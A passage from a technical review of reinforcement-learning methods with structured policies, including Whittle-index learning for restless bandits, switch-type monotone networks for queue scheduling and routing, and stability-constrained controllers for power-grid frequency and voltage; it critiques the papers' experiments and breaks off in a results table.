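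DeepTOP can therefore learn the Whittle index with nearly the same gradient, using the fee in place of the price and the arm's state in place of v. Because the fee is imaginary and doesn't affect how the arm's state changes, the algorithm can draw fees at random and reuse one record for many of them. Each arm has its own networks. The printed formula for the critic's error leaves out the fee, but the experiments must have included it, because a critic trained without it would give the same Q at every fee and push each index to the end of its range. The gradient theorem doesn't require indexability, but without indexability the learned numbers are only a local optimum of the objective, not Whittle indices.

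The training signal was not entirely new. *MARBLE* (2025) describes a table-based method that moves each index by the same difference between the Q-values of activating and resting. Nakhleh and Hou's contribution for bandits was to train a network with this signal, using a critic that takes the fee as an input.

Nakhleh and Hou tested DeepTOP on two kinds of bandit, with 3 of 10 arms, 5 of 20 or 6 of 30 active at a time. In one, each arm moves along a line of 100 states and earns more near the top. In the other, the arms are advertisements, and a customer's interest recovers with time after each display. They compared DeepTOP with three other methods for learning index policies, two of which also had neural-network versions, and report that DeepTOP reached the optimal average reward in all six settings. Nobody can compute the exact optimum for so many joint states, so "optimal" presumably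 means the reward of the true Whittle indices. One of the other methods, *NeurWIN* (2021), had matched the Whittle index on car charging after 600 training episodes, but it needs a simulator, whereas DeepTOP can learn while the system operates.

Training one small network per arm also avoids choosing among joint actions, whose number grows quickly with the number of arms. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of 10 arms and 4,845 ways to choose 4 of 20. In *Adaptive Scheduling* (2026), a paper on wireless sensors, deep Q-learning on the whole system was close to optimal with 5 arms, but with 10 and 20 arms it performed close to a greedy policy.

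Perfectly learned indices can still give the wrong decision. Yu and colleagues give the example of a station with one charger and three spaces, where charging earns nothing, a car that leaves C units short incurs a penalty of C², and next hour's costs are weighted by 0.4. Type A cars leave in one hour and need one unit, while type B cars leave in two hours and need two. Ignoring new arrivals, with one A and two Bs it is better to charge a B first, for a total cost of 1.8 against 2.0. With two As and one B it is better to charge an A first, for 1.4 against 2.0. Any fixed ranking of the two types is therefore wrong in one of these cases. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss from Whittle's policy vanishes as the station grows, provided traffic is light enough. In their simulations with Californian electricity prices, changing the ranking to favour cars with less spare time and more units to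 go improved on Whittle's policy by around 10%.

### DeepPOW: each device with its own limit

Whittle's policy maximises the total reward, so it may neglect an arm that earns little. A phone network can't neglect a customer who is guaranteed a minimum service. *Deep Index Policy for Multi-Resource Restless Matching Bandit* (Zamir and Hou, 2024) extended the gradient to several kinds of resource, such as different radio channels. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) then added a limit for every arm. Each arm produces a penalty as well as a reward, and its long-run discounted penalty must stay below a bound. The penalty can stand for energy used, time without service or anything else that depends on the arm's state and action.

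Each arm now has a charge m per unit of penalty as well as the activation fee λ, but an index must be a single number. Zamir and Hou therefore make m depend on λ. For every fee, they find the value of m that just enforces the arm's limit, or zero if the arm meets its limit without a charge. Their *penalty-optimal Whittle (POW) index* is the highest fee at which the arm still activates when m adjusts in this way. Like the Whittle index, it depends only on the arm itself, so devices can join or leave without the others having to recalculate.

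One of their test problems shows the effect. A device's channel quality s is a random whole number from 1 to 50 in each time slot, and the device delivers 0.3 + 0.02s packets when the base station serves it. Serving it has no effect on later channel quality, so its Whittle index is 0.3 + 0.02s, which is at most 1.3. Suppose the device must be served in at least 35% of slots. The best way to meet this requirement is to serve it when s is highest, from about s = 33 upwards. Below that level, the POW index equals the Whittle index. At or above it, the device should be served at any fee, which would make the index infinite, so Zamir and Hou cap m at 5. The index at s = 50 is then 6.3.

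The guarantee holds only for large systems. This device shares one slot with another that also needs 35% and with two stronger ones that need 5% each. Together the limits require 80% of the slots, but at least one of the four devices is in a priority state only about 62% of the time. The other slots go mostly to the stronger devices, so the first two fall short. With many copies of each device and proportionally more slots, the random variation in how many devices are in a priority state averages out. Zamir and Hou prove that the POW policy then earns the highest reward possible within all the limits, if the system settles into the same steady state from any starting point and one cut-off index separates the served devices from the rest.

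DeepPOW learns these indices when nobody knows how the devices behave. For each arm, one network outputs the index, another outputs m for a given fee, and a critic estimates Q for any fee and any m. The index network again learns from the difference in Q between activating and resting at its own output. (The theorem, as printed, omits the visit counts, but they are positive, so the direction of each index's update is right.)

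Zamir and Hou tested the method on three simulated wireless problems: the one above, keeping data fresh from battery-powered sensors with energy limits, and achieving high throughput with regular service. They trained for 400,000 steps and averaged 20 runs. With known dynamics, the POW policy's reward was close to an upper bound in all three problems. Whittle's policy had a higher reward but violated the limits, while two existing methods for handling limits had lower rewards than POW. DeepPOW reached about the same reward as the exact POW indices with violations close to zero, although a small violation remained with 60 devices and ten slots. It beat DeepTOP, with and without a rule that favours underserved devices. DeepTOP ignores the limits by design, so this comparison shows the benefit of including them in the index more than any advantage in learning speed.

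### When the best policy has no threshold

All of this assumes that the decision changes only once as the scalar rises. Occasional price spikes can break this assumption. Suppose a car needs one unit and has two hours left. The table shows how the current price predicts the next one. The station gets one of the three prices with equal probability.

| Price now | Price next hour | Value of charging now | Value of waiting | Difference |
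|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The best rule is to charge at 0.2, wait at 0.5 and charge at 0.8, before the spike gets worse. It earns 0.57 on average. No threshold on the price can produce this rule, and the best threshold policy, which charges at every price, earns 0.50. In a different setting, *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) separates sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from the gap between the best policy overall and the best in the chosen class, which does not. Data from more cars could help DeepTOP estimate the best threshold, but it would not close the 0.07 gap.

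Training might not even find the best threshold. If it starts with a threshold of 0.3, the difference is positive below the current threshold and negative above it, so the threshold stays between 0.2 and 0.5. The station then charges only at the lowest price and earns 0.47.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, show that gradient training can get stuck like this even when the class contains the best policy. They also give assumptions that rule this out, mainly that improving any policy in the class by one step yields another policy in the class. This holds in their example of a seller who receives random offers and sets one acceptance threshold for each market condition. The next offer depends on the market condition but not on the current offer, so within each market condition the value of waiting is the same for every offer and the improved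 policy is always a threshold. In the table, the value of waiting changes with the current price, so the assumption fails. Their guarantee also assumes exact gradients and a separate threshold for each market condition, so it doesn't directly cover DeepTOP's shared network and learned critic.

Sometimes a better description of the state fixes the problem. If v also records whether a spike has begun, the station can learn a low threshold for ordinary hours and a high one for spikes, which gives the best rule in the table. The critic can help detect the problem because its target doesn't assume a threshold policy. One can check whether its difference in Q changes sign more than once across the whole range of prices, although the critic may be unreliable at prices that rarely occur.

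## Queue control: a network that cannot break the switching rule

DeepTOP suits a decision that changes once as a single number rises. Choosing among several queues is harder because each has its own length and connection. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2025), in *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems*, built a network whose policy has the right shape whatever its weights. If the policy serves a queue, it still serves that queue when the queue gets longer.

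### Which queue to serve

In the *scheduling* problem, packets arrive at several queues that share one server, as when phones share a radio channel. In each time slot the controller observes every queue's length q and capacity y, the number of packets its link can carry in that slot. It then picks one queue to serve, and up to y packets leave it. The aim is to keep the long-run average cost low, where the cost might be the number of packets waiting.

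Wigmore and colleagues' smallest example has two queues, each of which receives a packet with probability 0.4 per slot. Each queue's link has capacity 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A controller that always served the longer queue, regardless of link capacity, would move at most 0.7 packets per slot on average, while 0.8 arrive, so the queues would grow forever. Always choosing the better link could move up to 1.11, so a good rule has to weigh queue length against link capacity.

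The researchers solved the example by policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the value of a policy and then improves the policy in every state. Because queues can grow without limit, the researchers solved versions with larger and larger limits on queue length until the policy stopped changing for queues of up to 20 packets. The computed policy serves the longer queue when the two links have equal capacity. If the capacities differ, a curve separates the states where it serves queue 1 from those where it serves queue 2. In both cases, if the policy serves queue 1 in some state, it would also do so if that queue were longer or its link were better.

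A policy with this property is *switch-type*. Write sᵢ for the state of queue i, here the pair (qᵢ, yᵢ). If the policy chooses i in some state, it also chooses i after any increase in the entries of sᵢ, as long as the other queues stay the same. (The printed definition requires every entry of sᵢ to rise, which would exclude the paper's own example, where only the length does.)

Several classic rules are switch-type. *MaxWeight* serves the queue with the highest q·y. If one queue has three packets and capacity 1, and another has two packets and capacity 2, their scores are 3 and 4, so MaxWeight serves the second. If the first queue grows to five packets, MaxWeight serves it instead, and continues to do so as it grows further. MaxWeight keeps the queues stable whenever any policy can, without knowing the arrival rates, but it doesn't always minimise the cost. *Join-the-shortest-queue* is for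 the reverse problem, *routing*, where each arriving packet must go to one of several servers. Its score is −q.

A rule is switch-type if it scores each queue by an increasing function of that queue's own state and picks the queue with the highest score. This is because an increase in sᵢ raises the score of queue i and leaves the other scores unchanged. Whittle's policy is therefore switch-type when its index increases with the state.

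The best policy is proven to be switch-type only for some systems. Wigmore and colleagues cite proofs for one queue feeding several servers, with an extension to several queues, and for keeping information fresh over a wireless broadcast channel. Tassiulas and Ephremides proved in 1993 that serving the longest connected queue minimises delay when every link carries either one packet or none and all links behave alike. The two-queue example, where capacity can be 2, has no proof, and the only evidence is the computed policy. The larger systems in the training experiments have no proof either.

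### Weights that are never negative

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the simplest monotone network back to Archer and Wang in 1993. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any of the layer's outputs. The same is then true of every later layer, including the final output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this by induction over the layers.

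Ordinary gradient training still works, because the network can store an unrestricted number w and use exp(w), w² or |w| as the weight. If an input should lower the output, the network uses its negative instead.

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never falls. This is because ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function is also convex. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) showed that for some monotone functions, the approximation error of every such network stays above a fixed amount.

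This restriction would rule out sensible queueing rules. Suppose three queues have the following states.

| Queue | Length q | Capacity y | Packets it can send | MaxWeight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller should serve queue 1, but a network of non-negative weights and ReLUs cannot rank queue 1 above both of the others. Such a network's score is convex, and queue 1's state is exactly halfway between the other two, so its score is at most the average of theirs.

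Activation functions that flatten at both ends, such as the sigmoid, avoid the problem. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activation is a step from 0 to 1. But these activations pass almost no gradient where they are flat, which slows training.

### The minimum of several maxima

In 1997 Sill, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on monotonicity penalties, proposed a different design, the *min-max network*. It divides linear units with non-negative weights into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these maxima. A unit's value never falls when an input rises, and taking maxima and minima preserves this property, so the output is monotone.

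In a small example, the network scores a queue by its length q alone. Group A contains the units 0.5q and 2q − 6, and group B contains 0.5q + 6 and 0.2q + 1.

| q | 0.5q | 2q − 6 | Maximum of A | 0.5q + 6 | 0.2q + 1 | Maximum of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 2.2 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

The score rises slowly up to q = 4, quickly from 4 to 8, and slowly again after that, so it is not convex. With enough units, a min-max network can approximate any smooth monotone function on a bounded region.

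*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) points out that this design also makes thresholds easy to compute. Each group reaches a score of 6 when its first unit does, and the network reaches 6 when its last group does. Group A reaches 6 at a queue length of min(12, 6) = 6 and group B at min(0, 25) = 0, so the network reaches 6 at a queue length of max(6, 0) = 6.

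The network's weakness is in training, because a single unit determines the output at any input and only that unit's weights get a gradient. At q = 6, that unit is 2q − 6. The unit 0.2q + 1 is below its neighbour at every queue length, so it never gets a gradient. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, calls such units silent and found that only a small fraction of the units were active after training. *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020) explains how this can happen from the start. When the initial weights are small, the first units to be updated grow, dominate their groups and prevent the rest from being updated.

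Igel replaced the hard maximum by a smooth one:

LSE(a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/β) · log( exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₙ) )

The same formula with −β in place of β gives a smooth minimum. Both still rise in every argument, so the network stays monotone. The smooth maximum exceeds the true one by at most log(n)/β, so the network can approximate everything the hard version can. Every unit now gets part of the gradient. In the example at q = 6 with β = 1, the silent unit's share is only about 0.006%. At Igel's starting value of β, about 0.37, it is about 2%, which is enough to move the unit. Training then adjusts β along with the weights. But the threshold no longer has a formula, so one has to search for it numerically.

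### Bending both ways with ReLU

Other designs keep ReLU and add its mirror image, −ReLU(−x), a concave function that rises until x = 0 and then stays flat. Richter and Wattenhofer (2019), in *Learning Policies through Quantile Regression*, combined the two with exponentiated weights in a reinforcement learning policy. Their network is monotone in the random number it uses to generate the action, but not necessarily in the state. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) added a third activation that is flat at both ends, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses their method for causal models.

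Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the third version is unnecessary. Applying the mirror image to x − 0.5, adding 1 and applying ReLU gives 0 below −0.5, 1 above 0.5 and a straight line between. Multiplying x by a large enough number before these steps makes the line as steep as needed, so two layers can approximate a step. They also showed that four layers can fit any monotone data if the activations alternate between ones that are flat on the left and ones that are flat on the right.

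They also removed the restriction on the weights' signs. Each layer computes

W⁺ · σ(x) + W⁻ · σ(−x) + b

where σ is the activation, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A negative weight multiplies a term that falls with x, so the product still rises. With ReLU and a weight of −2, the term is −6 at x = −3, −2 at x = −1 and 0 from x = 0 onwards. Negative weights thus supply the concave pieces, and training chooses the mix by moving weights across zero.

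Two other families of networks also guarantee monotonicity, but with different drawbacks. Lattice networks store values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them, but the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Lipschitz networks limit how steep an ordinary network can be and add a straight line at least as steep as that limit, so the sum cannot fall. The user must choose the limit in advance, and it caps how steep the result can be.

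Min-max designs are still in use. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) changes the smoothing so that doubling the inputs exactly doubles the output, which its optimisation problem requires.

### One score for every queue

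Wigmore and colleagues took their layer from Kim and Lee's *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (2024). It uses exp(w) as the weight and ReLU-N, which is ReLU capped at N, as the activation. ReLU-N has a convex lower bend and a concave upper bend, so the network is not limited to convex functions.

The same network scores every queue, taking only that queue's state as input. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(score) by the sum of them all. Raising sᵢ, the state of queue i, raises that queue's score and leaves the others unchanged, so the probability of serving queue i cannot fall. During training, the controller samples a queue from these probabilities because PPO needs random choices for exploration. In testing, it serves the queue with the highest score.

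This design cannot represent every switch-type policy. Its choice between two queues cannot depend on a third, although the best decision sometimes does, as in Yu and colleagues' example of a station with two types of car. It also gives two queues in the same state the same score, even if one has a much higher arrival rate, unless the state includes the arrival rates.

### Training on one system at a time

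In the first experiments, the researchers trained a separate policy for each queueing system. The scheduling systems had four queues, with arrival and service rates drawn at random between 0 and 3 packets per slot. The routing systems had eight servers, with service rates between 0 and 1, and one packet arrived in every slot. The researchers simulated MaxWeight on each scheduling system and join-the-shortest-queue on each routing system, and redrew any system whose average cost exceeded 200, assuming that no policy could stabilise it. They kept five systems of each kind.

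On each system, the switch-type network and an ordinary one were trained with PPO for a million slots. The settings were the same except for the learning rate, which was tuned separately for each network. The best rate was 0.003 for the switch-type network and 0.0003 for the ordinary one.

The switch-type network needed fewer slots than the other network to beat the classic rule in both problems. After training, the two networks had practically the same average cost on every system. Enforcing the shape therefore improved sample efficiency, as the theory would suggest.

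Much of the faster learning may come from a better starting policy. Before training, all weights in the switch-type network are already positive, so in the routing problem its score rises with capacity and falls with queue length, which is close to a sensible routing rule. The untrained network often beat the untrained ordinary one, and in routing it improved only slightly during training. Scheduling leaves more to learn. If the untrained score roughly adds length and capacity, a queue of 50 packets with a dead link scores higher than a queue of three packets that could send all three.

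The researchers also chose the learning rates that gave the lowest final cost, not the fastest learning. A higher rate might have made the ordinary network learn faster but end with a slightly higher cost, so the measured difference in speed depends partly on that choice.

Wigmore and colleagues take the equal final costs as a sign that the best policy is switch-type in these problems, but the evidence is weaker than that because PPO might have missed the best policy with both networks. The result does show that a single score for all queues, without any information about their rates, was as good as anything PPO found with an ordinary network.

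### Ninety-five systems that training never used

The second experiment tested whether one policy could control many systems. The researchers generated 100 systems of each kind, trained one policy on five of them together, and tested it on all 100 without further training. Training took two million slots per system.

The policy now needs each queue's rates as inputs to identify the system it is controlling. A monotone network also needs a direction for each rate. No theorem supplied these directions, so the researchers trained the switch-type network with different signs and kept the best. For scheduling, the score rises with a queue's arrival rate and falls with its average service rate. This is plausible, since a queue whose link is usually good can wait.

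The table shows average cost relative to the classic rule, which is MaxWeight for scheduling and join-the-shortest-queue for routing. A value below 1 means a lower cost than the classic rule. The rows marked "failures removed" leave out systems where a network's cost was more than five times that of the classic rule. The switch-type network had no such failures.

| Test | Ordinary network | Switch-type network |
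|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 5 training systems | 6.90 | 0.860 |
| The same, failures removed (1 system) | 0.907 | 0.860 |
| Scheduling, 95 new systems | 33.7 | 0.870 |
| The same, failures removed (19 systems) | 1.20 | 0.870 |
| Routing, 5 training systems | 0.571 | 0.550 |
| Routing, 95 new systems | 1.03 | 0.625 |
| The same, failures removed (1 system) | 0.938 | 0.625 |

The paper reports that the switch-type network did better than the ordinary network by a factor of 38.7 on new scheduling systems. That number means little, because it comes from queues that kept growing until the simulation stopped after 50,000 slots. In those failures, the ordinary network's cost averaged about 164 times MaxWeight's, and a longer test would have raised that figure. The failure counts are more informative, with the ordinary network failing on 19 of the 95 new systems and the switch-type network on none.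 On the other 76, the ordinary network was still 20% worse than MaxWeight on average, while the switch-type network was 13% better than MaxWeight over all 95.

The ordinary network also failed on one of the five systems it had trained on, although it matched the switch-type network when each system had its own policy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of learning several systems at once, not only from poor generalisation.

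The network achieves a 37% routing gain over join-the-shortest-queue partly because it gets the servers' average speeds as inputs, while the classic rule ignores server speed. A rule that sends each packet to the server with the shortest expected wait would be a stricter benchmark.

More importantly, monotonicity may not have caused the better generalisation. Besides being monotone, the switch-type network differs from the ordinary one by using one scoring network for all the queues. In scheduling, the ordinary network takes in eight rates at once and gets only five combinations of them in training, so it could treat the rates as labels for the five systems. The shared network scores one queue at a time, so it gets 20 different pairs of rates from the same systems. That alone should help it on new systems. The experiments don't include a shared scoring network with unrestricted weights, which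 would separate the two effects.

Rashwan and colleagues did run ablations on a different task. They trained networks to find feasible points for an optimisation algorithm, including one that sets transmit power in a phone network. Enforcing monotonicity together with the scaling property substantially improved the quality of the solutions, and the improvements were among the largest when data were scarce. The grocery test showed the same pattern.

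### Proving monotonicity after training

One could instead train an unrestricted network and then prove that it has the required shape. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for ReLU networks over a bounded region. Plotting the output against each feature separately is not enough. In the paper's example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a network's output rises with each of four features separately around one person's record, yet lowering several of them together raises the predicted risk.

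The method uses the fact that a ReLU unit is either off, with slope zero, or on, with a constant slope. Take the network

f(q) = 3 · ReLU(q) − 2 · ReLU(q − 2)

for q between 0 and 10. The slope is 3 while only the first unit is on, and 1 once both are on, so f is monotone despite the negative weight. If only the second unit were on, the slope would be −2, but no q makes that happen. A certificate has to rule out every such combination. With two units there are four combinations, and with 100 units there are about 10³⁰.

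Liu and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear programme. Each unit has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and linear constraints tie these variables to the input. The solver finds the lowest slope anywhere in the region, and the network is certified if that slope is not negative. The solver also computes lower bounds on the slope as it runs, so it can stop as soon as a bound is at least zero.

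The network trains with a squared penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random points in each step, then goes through certification. If certification fails, the penalty weight increases tenfold and training resumes. The lowest slope always ended slightly below zero, so the researchers added a small safety margin b. However, their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², allows slopes as low as −b, because it has no gradient until the slope falls below that value. A correct version would be max(0, b − slope)².

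The computation needed for certification grows quickly with network size, and Kim and Lee argue that it becomes prohibitive. Certifying a two-layer network with 100 units in the first layer took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 cores, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 units. They split deeper networks into pairs of layers and certify each pair, so the training penalty has to push every pair towards monotonicity. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if some pairs are not. A related method, COMET (2020), corrects the network's output to make it monotone, but it solves a hard logical problem for every prediction, which would be too slow for a controller that decides in every time slot.

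A certificate covers queues only up to the edge of the chosen region, while the switch-type network needs no region. An ordinary network with one output per queue obeys the switching rule if output i minus each other output never falls as an entry of sᵢ rises. Checking this for four queues with two inputs each takes 24 certificates.

Certification can also cover shapes that non-negative weights cannot impose, such as the full set of slope bounds in Amazon's lost-sales problem. Each slope of a ReLU network is a sum over its active units, so the same solver could check all the bounds. Amazon's networks use exponential linear units, which would first have to be approximated by piecewise-linear functions.

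### What the constraint costs

Maggiar and colleagues object that monotone networks have limited expressiveness and are difficult to train. Liu and colleagues' tests support the first objection. On COMPAS, a network with non-negative weights was 67.3% accurate, while a certified network of the same size reached 68.8%. The certified networks also used negative weights, which a non-negative design forbids. In four examples, 28% to 43% of the paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights.

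But the non-negative network in that comparison had the same structure as the certified one, apparently including its ReLU activations, so it could represent only convex functions of the monotone inputs. Sartor and colleagues tested a non-negative network with sigmoid activations on the same kind of data. Their table also reports results for predicting blog comments, loan defaults, fuel consumption and heart disease.

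| Network | COMPAS accuracy | Blog error | Loan accuracy | Fuel error | Heart accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Certified (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8% | 0.159 | 65.2% | – | – |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3% | 0.150 | 65.0% | 7.44 | 88% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

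The plain non-negative network equalled or beat the certified one on all three datasets they share, so the poor result in the earlier test probably came from the activation function, not the weights. The plain network was much worse than the newer designs on fuel consumption, where three of seven inputs are monotone. The hard min-max network did badly almost everywhere, as expected from its silent units. The first three datasets are a weak test, though, because most of their inputs are unconstrained and, as Igel notes, results on such data can reflect how a network handles those inputs.

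The objection about training has better support. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that non-negative weights can make the values inside a network explode because nothing cancels, and it uses small initial weights and weight decay to prevent this. Sartor and colleagues show that badly chosen initial weights can also stop learning. With non-positive weights, ReLU, zero constants and positive inputs, every unit in the first layer outputs zero and no gradient gets through. Their design that allows weights of either sign trained well from a standard initialization. The queueing experiments show no such problems, since the switch-type network learned faster than the ordinary one with a learning rate ten times higher.

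The upper limit in ReLU-N could still cause a problem when queues are long. Suppose a unit multiplies the queue length by 0.1 and has a limit of 6. It outputs 6 for every queue longer than 60, so it passes the same value to the next layer for 80 packets as for 300. Once every unit has reached its limit, the score is constant. This satisfies the switch-type definition but gives the policy no reason to serve the longer queue, whereas MaxWeight's score keeps growing with the queue. None of the 95 test systems exposed this weakness, but the researchers had discarded every system where the classic rule's average cost exceeded 200, so very long queues were probably rare. Replacing the scoring network with a smooth min-max network, or one built from Sartor and colleagues' layers, could keep the policy switch-type and let the score grow without limit.

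## Power-grid control: monotone controllers with a stability proof

Wigmore and colleagues built the switching rule into their network because the best queueing policy probably follows it. Power-grid researchers build in a similar shape because they can prove that every controller with that shape brings the grid back to rest after a disturbance. The proofs do not establish that the best controller has this shape, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't.

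### Inverters that respond to a drift

The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step and set its frequency, normally 50 or 60 cycles per second. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic converters that can change their output almost instantly. An inverter can help stabilize the frequency by supplying more power when it is low and less when it is high. This response is called primary frequency control. The usual rule, *linear droop*, makes the change in power proportional to the frequency's deviation from its normal value.

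Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, replaced the straight line with a small neural network for each inverter. Each network takes only the frequency deviation ω at the inverter's own connection point (a *bus*) and outputs u(ω), the power the inverter holds back. The inverters don't communicate. To have the required shape, u must rise with ω and be zero when ω is zero.

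### An energy that can only fall

The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is lowest when the system is at rest. If it falls along every path, the system must settle. A single generator tied by one line to a very large grid shows the idea. Let δ be the angle by which the generator runs ahead of the grid. Then δ changes at rate ω, and

M · (rate of change of ω) = −D·ω − u(ω) − B·sin δ

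where M is the generator's inertia, D its natural damping and B·sin δ the power flowing out along the line. Take the energy

E = ½Mω² + B(1 − cos δ)

The first term is the kinetic energy, and the second is the energy stored in the line, as in a stretched spring. The line terms cancel in the time derivative of E, leaving dE/dt = −D·ω² − ω·u(ω), so E falls whenever u has the same sign as ω.

So far the response only needs the right sign. It has to be monotone because a real grid has many generators and nothing holds its frequency at the nominal value. After a permanent loss of supply, all the buses settle at a shared deviation ω*, which depends on the size of the loss. The energy must then be lowest at ω*, and bus i contributes

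−D(ωᵢ − ω*)² − (ωᵢ − ω*) · (uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

to its rate of change. The second product must not be negative for any ω*, since nobody knows ω* in advance, and that is the definition of a response that never falls. Suppose a response is 3 at a deviation of 1 and only 1 at a deviation of 2. Its sign is right everywhere, but if the grid should settle at 1, then at 2 the product is 1 · (1 − 3) = −2, and the inverter feeds energy into the swing. Cui and colleagues add a small extra term to the energy to show that the deviation also shrinks exponentially.

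The argument doesn't depend on the values of the inertia, damping or line parameters, so it still holds when they change. It does assume lossless lines, constant voltages and angle differences below 90° between connected buses. Cui and colleagues state that the grid settles from every starting point within that 90° region, at any initial frequencies. Their proof shows that energy decreases while the grid is in the region, but not that the grid stays there. For example, with M = B = 1, a generator that starts at angle 0 with ω = 2 has an energy of 2, but needs only 1 to reach 90°. It will leave the region unless damping removes the excess first. The claim is safe for starting points whose energy is too low to reach the boundary.

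### A rising function from stacked ReLUs

With a single input, a monotone network is much easier to build than the multi-input designs for queues. Cui and colleagues add up ReLU units that switch on one after another as ω grows. For example,

f(ω) = 2·ReLU(ω) − 1.5·ReLU(ω − 0.1) + 3·ReLU(ω − 0.3)

| Deviation ω | Active units | Slope up to this point | f(ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
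| 0.2 | 2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 0.65 |

The slope on each stretch is the running total of the weights, so f never falls as long as no running total is negative. Individual weights may be negative, so the curve can flatten and then steepen again. To maintain this condition during training, the program stores the slopes (2, 0.5 and 3.5) as non-negative numbers and computes each weight as the difference between neighbouring slopes. It also stores the distances between the switching points as non-negative numbers. A mirrored set of units handles negative deviations, and a final step clips the output to the inverter's limits, which keeps the function monotone. With enough units, the sum can approximate any bounded, smooth monotone function through the origin.

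### The New England test

Cui and colleagues trained the networks through a differentiable simulator of a standard 39-bus, 10-generator test grid based on New England. Training minimized the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus 0.01 times the average squared action. They tested the trained networks on a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof.

Over a range of starting disturbances, the monotone networks achieved a cost 11.39% lower than linear droop with optimised slopes. Their cost was also 5.41% lower than that of the same networks trained with REINFORCE, an older method related to PPO that needs no gradient through the simulator. Training took 18 minutes, compared with 70 for REINFORCE. After a sudden rise in load, the largest frequency deviation was about the same as with droop, but the inverters used much less control effort.

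An unconstrained network's training loss also stabilized, at a somewhat higher value than the monotone network's. But when the researchers ran the unconstrained network on the detailed model, the frequencies and angles oscillated violently. Each training run simulated only two seconds, so slowly growing oscillations may have barely affected the loss. Cui and colleagues show an example of this failure but don't measure how often it happens.

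### Voltage, and the number of failures

Voltage is a more local problem. On a sunny afternoon, solar panels can push a neighbourhood's voltage too high, and in the evening heavy use can pull it too low. Inverters correct this with *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but raises the voltage where a device injects it. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) lets each inverter set how fast its reactive power changes, based only on its own voltage. This rate is zero while the voltage is within 5% of nominal. Outside that band, it must strictly decrease as the voltage rises.

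The proof needs a different energy. For a single device whose action u changes the voltage at rate X·u, the energy is ½X·u², which reflects the size of the action. The energy's rate of change is the slope of the control rule times (X·u)², which is negative when the rule slopes downwards. With many devices, each device adds a term equal to the slope of its rule times the squared rate of change of its voltage, so the devices cannot counteract each other indefinitely.

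Shi and colleagues added this shape to DDPG and tested it on a model of a 56-bus grid in Southern California with five controlled solar plants. Over 500 disturbances, the voltage took 31.96 steps on average to recover, compared with 48.38 under a linear rule, and the control cost was 33.38% lower. Plain DDPG left voltages outside the band in 30–40% of the tests. Its average recovery time, 42.87 steps, was still shorter than the linear rule's, but that average understates how long it took to recover because the researchers stopped every run after 100 steps.

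*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to four versions of two standard grids, with 500 disturbances each. The three-phase versions model all three conductors of a real line, with unequal loads. This time the linear rule had trained slopes. The table gives the average number of steps to recovery.

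| Grid | Linear | Monotone | Plain DDPG, all runs | Plain DDPG, successful runs | Plain DDPG, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.31 | 4.47 | 6.61 | 2.31 | about 4% |
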